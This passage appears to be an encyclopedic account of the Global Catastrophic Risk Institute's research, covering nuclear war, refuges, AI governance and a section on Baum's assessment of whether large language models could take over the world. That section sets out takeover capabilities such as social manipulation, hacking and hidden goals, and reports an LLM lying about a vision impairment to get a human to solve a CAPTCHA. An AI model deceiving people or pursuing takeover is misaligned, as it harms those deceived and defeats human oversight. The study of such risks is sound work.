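This count covers everything under the CV's "Journal Articles" heading and gives each article one main subject, based on its title and Baum's short description. It leaves out book chapters, reports, reviews, comments and replies. The May 2025 CV listed one of the two recent AI articles as forthcoming, but the *Publications* list on Baum's website now dates it to 2025.

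GCRI's work extends beyond Baum's articles. Its *Publications* page lists 62 academic works, including chapters and technical reports, and counting them the same way gives a similar pattern. The table omits one article, on the value of diversity, that still has no publication year.

| Period | Baum's journal articles mainly on AI | GCRI's academic works mainly on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 19 |
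| 2017–2021 | 14 of 19 | 19 of 31 |
| 2022–2025 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 11 |

The second column is hardly an independent check, because Baum is an author of 56 of the 62 works. AI's share for 2017 to 2021 is lower in that column because GCRI published much of its work on nuclear war, and on catastrophic risk in general, as reports and chapters. The shift to AI peaked in 2021, when all nine publications in GCRI's annual report were on AI. GCRI attributed this to Irlam's funding.

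Across the field, the proportions of papers on different risks have stayed fairly similar since about 2010, according to Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They grouped papers that mention global catastrophic or existential risk by the sources they cite, and found the most papers on AI, with climate change a close second. Some of those papers mention the risks only in passing, so the comparison with GCRI is rough. Still, GCRI's shift toward AI fits the change in its funding better than it fits any general change in what researchers were studying.

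### Nuclear war and survival

In its first years, GCRI worked mostly on nuclear war and on what survivors of a catastrophe would need. In a 2013 study, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modeled how the United States or Russia could mistake a false alarm for a real attack and launch what it believed was a counterattack.

Two papers from 2015 dealt with surviving a global catastrophe. In one, Baum and four co-authors looked at ways to keep people fed if a catastrophe devastated farming worldwide. In the other, he, Haqq-Misra and the engineer David Denkenberger set out design criteria for refuges where a small population could live through one. By Baum's (2026) summary, such refuges must provide food, function independently of the surface and get rid of their waste heat underground.

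A third paper from that year drew much more attention. In it Baum argued that the danger of nuclear winter called for major changes in the weapons countries use to deter war, and explored alternatives to large nuclear arsenals. The journal Contemporary Security Policy published a symposium on the idea, with a reply from Baum, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ran a roundtable, where one of his contributions concerned biological weapons. The paper was a finalist for the journal's prize for the best article of the year, one of the few outside judgments of a single GCRI paper.

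GCRI continued to study nuclear war as it turned to AI. In 2018 it published a model of the probability of nuclear war that covers 14 scenarios and 60 historical incidents, including the Cuban Missile Crisis and a false alarm that a bear set off at an American air base. A companion model covers the harm from nuclear explosions, including blast, radiation and people's reactions. GCRI believed these were the most detailed models of nuclear war risk ever published openly. The count of Baum's articles excludes both models because they did not appear in a journal.

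### Early work on superintelligence and AGI projects

Baum had already studied AI when he helped found GCRI. In January 2011, he and two co-authors had published a survey of experts on when AI might reach human level, and the answers varied widely.

In 2017 Barrett and Baum published ASI-PATH, a model of how artificial superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. It covers AI that improves itself recursively, with each gain in ability helping it make the next. They intended the model for risk and decision analysis, the approach they had used for nuclear war. Because no such AI existed, they had no equivalent of the historical nuclear false alarms to work from. In another 2017 paper, they and Roman Yampolskiy modeled expert disagreement about superintelligence.

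GCRI also surveyed AGI research and development projects around the world. In a 2017 survey, Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries and classified them by factors relevant to safety, ethics and policy. A 2020 update led by Fitzgerald found 72 projects in 37 countries. Part of the increase may come from GCRI's improved method and fuller coverage of the field.

The 2020 survey also found that the projects had become smaller and more geographically spread out. More were in private companies, more had humanitarian goals, and fewer had open-source code. Unlike GCRI's superintelligence models, such surveys provided information about actual groups that a government or company might want to influence.

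In two 2018 papers, Baum considered how public debate about superintelligence might go wrong. He warned that people could use skepticism about it as a political tool, much as they had with climate change. He also thought that preventing misinformation might work better than correcting it later. In another paper that year, he urged people concerned with present-day AI and people concerned with its long-term risks to stop arguing and look for projects that would help both.

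### AI governance and ethics

By 2021 GCRI was writing less about how an AI catastrophe might happen and more about which institutions could prevent one. De Neufville and Baum reviewed research on collective action problems, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. In a race to develop AI, for example, each developer may cut back on safety for fear of falling behind. The two reviewers thought earlier writing on AI races had used too little of what social scientists already knew about such problems.

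Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Baum studied corporate governance, the ways people direct and constrain a company. They examined nine types of actors, including managers, workers, investors, governments and the media, and concluded that the best results often come when several types act together. For instance, workers who object to a project have more influence if investors or journalists object too.

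Cihon, Schuett and Baum also studied AI certification with Moritz Kleinaltenkamp. A developer usually knows far more about its system than a customer does, and a certificate can show the customer that the system or the company meets some standard. They found only seven certification programs, some active and some only proposed, so they relied partly on experience from other fields. GCRI called the paper the first research study of certification for governing AI.

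Owe and Baum found that AI ethics paid little attention to nonhumans, and they criticized popular phrases such as "AI for people" and "human-compatible AI" for leaving them out. They argued that this neglect could be catastrophic if someone built an advanced AGI whose values covered only humans. In February 2022, Baum presented this argument in a seminar called "Nonhuman-compatible AI" for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

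Baum raised a related objection to the idea that AI should follow the combined values of society. In 2020 he pointed out that someone must first decide who counts as part of society. In a later paper he added that anyone who can change which people count, or what those people believe, could change the values that an AI system follows. GCRI introduced that paper with examples of similar manipulation in elections, such as vote suppression, disinformation and genocide.

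### Outreach to Congress and standards bodies

GCRI's largest outreach effort in 2018 was on AI and national security. Its members took part in many discussions with senior congressional staff and other policy insiders, and helped colleagues from other organizations do the same. Baum had come to believe that difficulty acting on its understanding of the risks held GCRI back more than gaps in that understanding.

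In a report that also asked for donations, GCRI said this work had a "tangible impact" on the policy debate, mainly by raising concern about unintended harm from AI. GCRI did not name a law, policy document or official position that changed as a result.

From early 2021, Barrett encouraged the National Institute of Standards and Technology to cover catastrophic risks in its AI framework. Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute helped arrange his work with the agency. Meanwhile, Baum and Owe joined the expert group writing a standard for the engineering association IEEE on how organizations should govern AI. They wanted the standard to address catastrophic risks and the interests of nonhumans.

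The further funding Barrett obtained suggests that a funder valued the work, and his later job at a federal risk agency suggests that officials respected his expertise. Neither shows that the agency took his advice or what he changed in the framework, which was still unfinished when GCRI wrote its 2021 report.

GCRI was also unsure how much to tell governments about AGI. Officials who learn about it may regulate it, but they may also decide to build it, perhaps without adequate safety standards. GCRI interviewed knowledgeable people about this in 2021, but by the end of the year it had neither settled the question nor published anything on it.

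### Whether language models could take over

After ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, GCRI had actual systems to assess. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) asked whether large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind such chatbots, could take control of the world with disastrous results. He listed seven characteristics, based largely on Bostrom's work, that an AI system might need to do this, and compared them with what LLMs could do.

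| Characteristic | Meaning | Baum's assessment of LLMs at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Increasing its own abilities | Gains in narrow areas such as coding, while human-led research drove overall progress |
| Strategizing | Planning for distant goals against intelligent opponents | Poor, even on basic tasks |
| Social manipulation | Getting people to help it, knowingly or not | Some ability to deceive |
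| Hacking | Exploiting security flaws for its own purposes | Useful to human hackers, but apparently unable to run major operations alone |
| Technology research | Inventing technology that gives it power over people | Helpful to human scientists, but prone to making things up |
| Economic productivity | Earning resources or replacing human labor | Able to raise workers' output, but too unreliable to run an economy |
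| Dangerous goals | Having aims that would lead to takeover and catastrophe | Unclear |

Baum combined the seven characteristics in a formula. The risk equals the probability that an AI system is able to take over, multiplied by the probability that it would then do so with catastrophic results. The first probability depends on the first six characteristics and perhaps on others, and the second depends on the system's goals. Baum did not put numbers into the formula because he thought the uncertainty was too great. He also warned that the characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover.

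Baum considered strategizing arguably the most important of the seven, and LLMs did worst at it. In one test he cited, researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that would still make sense with the words in reverse order, such as "Alice likes Bob". GPT-4 offered "We need both to survive", which is nonsense when reversed. LLMs did better at social manipulation. One reportedly told a human worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs.

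On his website, Baum now summarizes the paper as finding that LLMs fell short on all seven characteristics, but the paper is less definite about the seventh. Baum wrote that an LLM's goal of choosing the best next piece of text could in principle lead it to seize the world's computing resources. Alternatively, an LLM might have no understanding of a world outside its text and so wouldn't try to do this, but then it probably couldn't take over anyway.

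He advised watching for growth in these abilities and being ready to act, for example by halting research, if warning signs appeared. Until then, stronger measures might not be justified. As an example of how such measures could go wrong, he used AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a worldwide ban on new LLMs, with airstrikes on illegal data centers if necessary. Some of the leading AI countries have nuclear weapons, so enforcing the ban could raise the risk of nuclear war. Few of GCRI's AI papers argue so directly for studying different risks together.

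Monitoring might miss capabilities that an AI system hides, a weakness Baum partly acknowledged. He thought LLMs posed a low continuing risk of takeover, mainly because deep learning, the technique behind them, seemed to have fundamental limits. But experts disagreed about those limits, and he advised readers not to rely heavily on any one person's opinion, including his own.

The evidence came mostly from GPT-4 and earlier models, and AI has since advanced so far that the paper's assessment no longer describes the leading systems. The change is especially clear in hacking. According to *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, the most advanced models increase the speed, scale and complexity of cyberattacks, though they also strengthen defenses. Under Baum's method, such advances are a reason to repeat the assessment, but his publication list has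 no later research paper that does so.

Baum has instead updated his views in shorter commentaries. In April 2025 he noted that expert opinion was sharply divided, and he remained skeptical of an AI takeover. He cited the theory that LLMs are "bags of heuristics", collections of rules of thumb without general understanding. In April 2026 he described a year of mixed progress and proposed a strategy suited to the difficult politics of the United States. A July 2026 commentary covered recent AI cybersecurity incidents and the US policy response. On his website that month, he still called an imminent takeover unlikely, but with "some worrying uncertainty".

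### Climate, natural risks and COVID-19

Most of GCRI's research after 2022 was on subjects other than AI. Irlam's last listed AI grant was for 2022, and once the money ended, Baum had less reason to concentrate on AI, even though public interest in it was growing quickly.

In his 2024 paper on climate change, Baum addressed a dispute over whether it is a global catastrophic risk. He thought earlier studies had defined such risks too narrowly. After comparing climate change with nuclear winter, he concluded that it does qualify, because nobody can rule out extreme global harm. Treating uncertainty as a reason to include a risk could also let in many other poorly understood threats.

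In a 2023 paper, Baum argued that natural catastrophes may be more likely than earlier studies had estimated. He looked at the history of civilization, whereas researchers often point to humanity's long survival of natural hazards. The history of civilization is more relevant if the concern includes the collapse of civilization and not only extinction. Jehn and colleagues cite the paper as a challenge to the whole idea of "natural" catastrophic risk.

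The COVID-19 pandemic also let Baum return to the subject of refuges. He and Vanessa Adams studied China and Western Australia, which had kept infections low for two years by limiting contact with the outside. Unlike the isolated shelters in his 2015 paper, these were ordinary places with large populations, and they showed that a refuge could work against a pandemic without being underground or tiny.

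In 2024 GCRI published a survey, led by Gary Ackerman, of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from around the world. The questions covered whether COVID-19 came from wild animals or from scientific research, and what its origin meant for future pandemics. The survey can't settle where the virus came from, but expert opinion on the question is useful because the two possible origins call for different precautions.

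### Peace, militaries and democracy

Since April 2025 Baum has written mainly short commentaries for GCRI. GCRI published five commentaries in 2025 and 16 in 2026 up to July 1, and Baum wrote 11 of the 16. His one journal article dated 2026 is about the distant future and proposes that humanity keep Earth and its surroundings roughly as they are while transforming the rest of the cosmos.

War was one of GCRI's main subjects. In March 2026 it held a symposium on world peace, a collection of articles by outside experts on whether and how to pursue it. Baum was interested partly because better relations between rival countries could make several catastrophic risks easier to manage. That month he also wrote that the Iran war was an example of terrible decision-making and had consequences for nuclear proliferation, AI and climate change.

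In the August 2026 report on militaries, Baum and his co-authors considered how armed forces fight, develop technology, affect the environment, operate in space and help manage disasters. A military can therefore raise some catastrophic risks and lower others, which makes it a natural subject for research that spans several risks.

Baum wrote more about democracy than about AI in this period. He began a series on democracy and global catastrophic risk in April 2025 out of concern about the 2024 election and the Trump administration that followed. By July 2026 he had published seven articles in the series, on subjects including public participation, government procedure, corruption and political organizing. In one, he proposed "democratic welfarism" as the successor to the New Deal and to the free-market politics that replaced it. In another, he discussed research finding that many Americans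 consider the status quo catastrophic.

In his July 2026 letter, Baum called the administration a major problem but traced many of the country's troubles to the 1970s, when Americans became more individualistic and less active in civic life. He also criticized his profession's usual practice of giving politically neutral advice on risk directly to officials. He now thinks this leaves out ordinary citizens and does nothing to build the political strength needed when officials make bad decisions.

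The criticism applies to much of GCRI's own earlier work. In 2015 Baum was proudest of GCRI's contact with officials and diplomats, and its 2018 work with congressional staff followed the same model. In 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, GCRI concluded that being nonpartisan was still important. Baum does not reject expert advice, which he thinks can help citizens decide what to fight for.

As evidence, Baum points to the movement for nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which he believes helped end the Cold War, and to climate campaigners who succeeded in the 2010s only after they turned to the grassroots. These cases show that public campaigns can matter, though their effect is hard to separate from that of other events at the time. But Baum also considers public opposition to nuclear power harmful and blames it on misperceptions of risk, so by his own account, citizens can organize effectively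 for the wrong policy.
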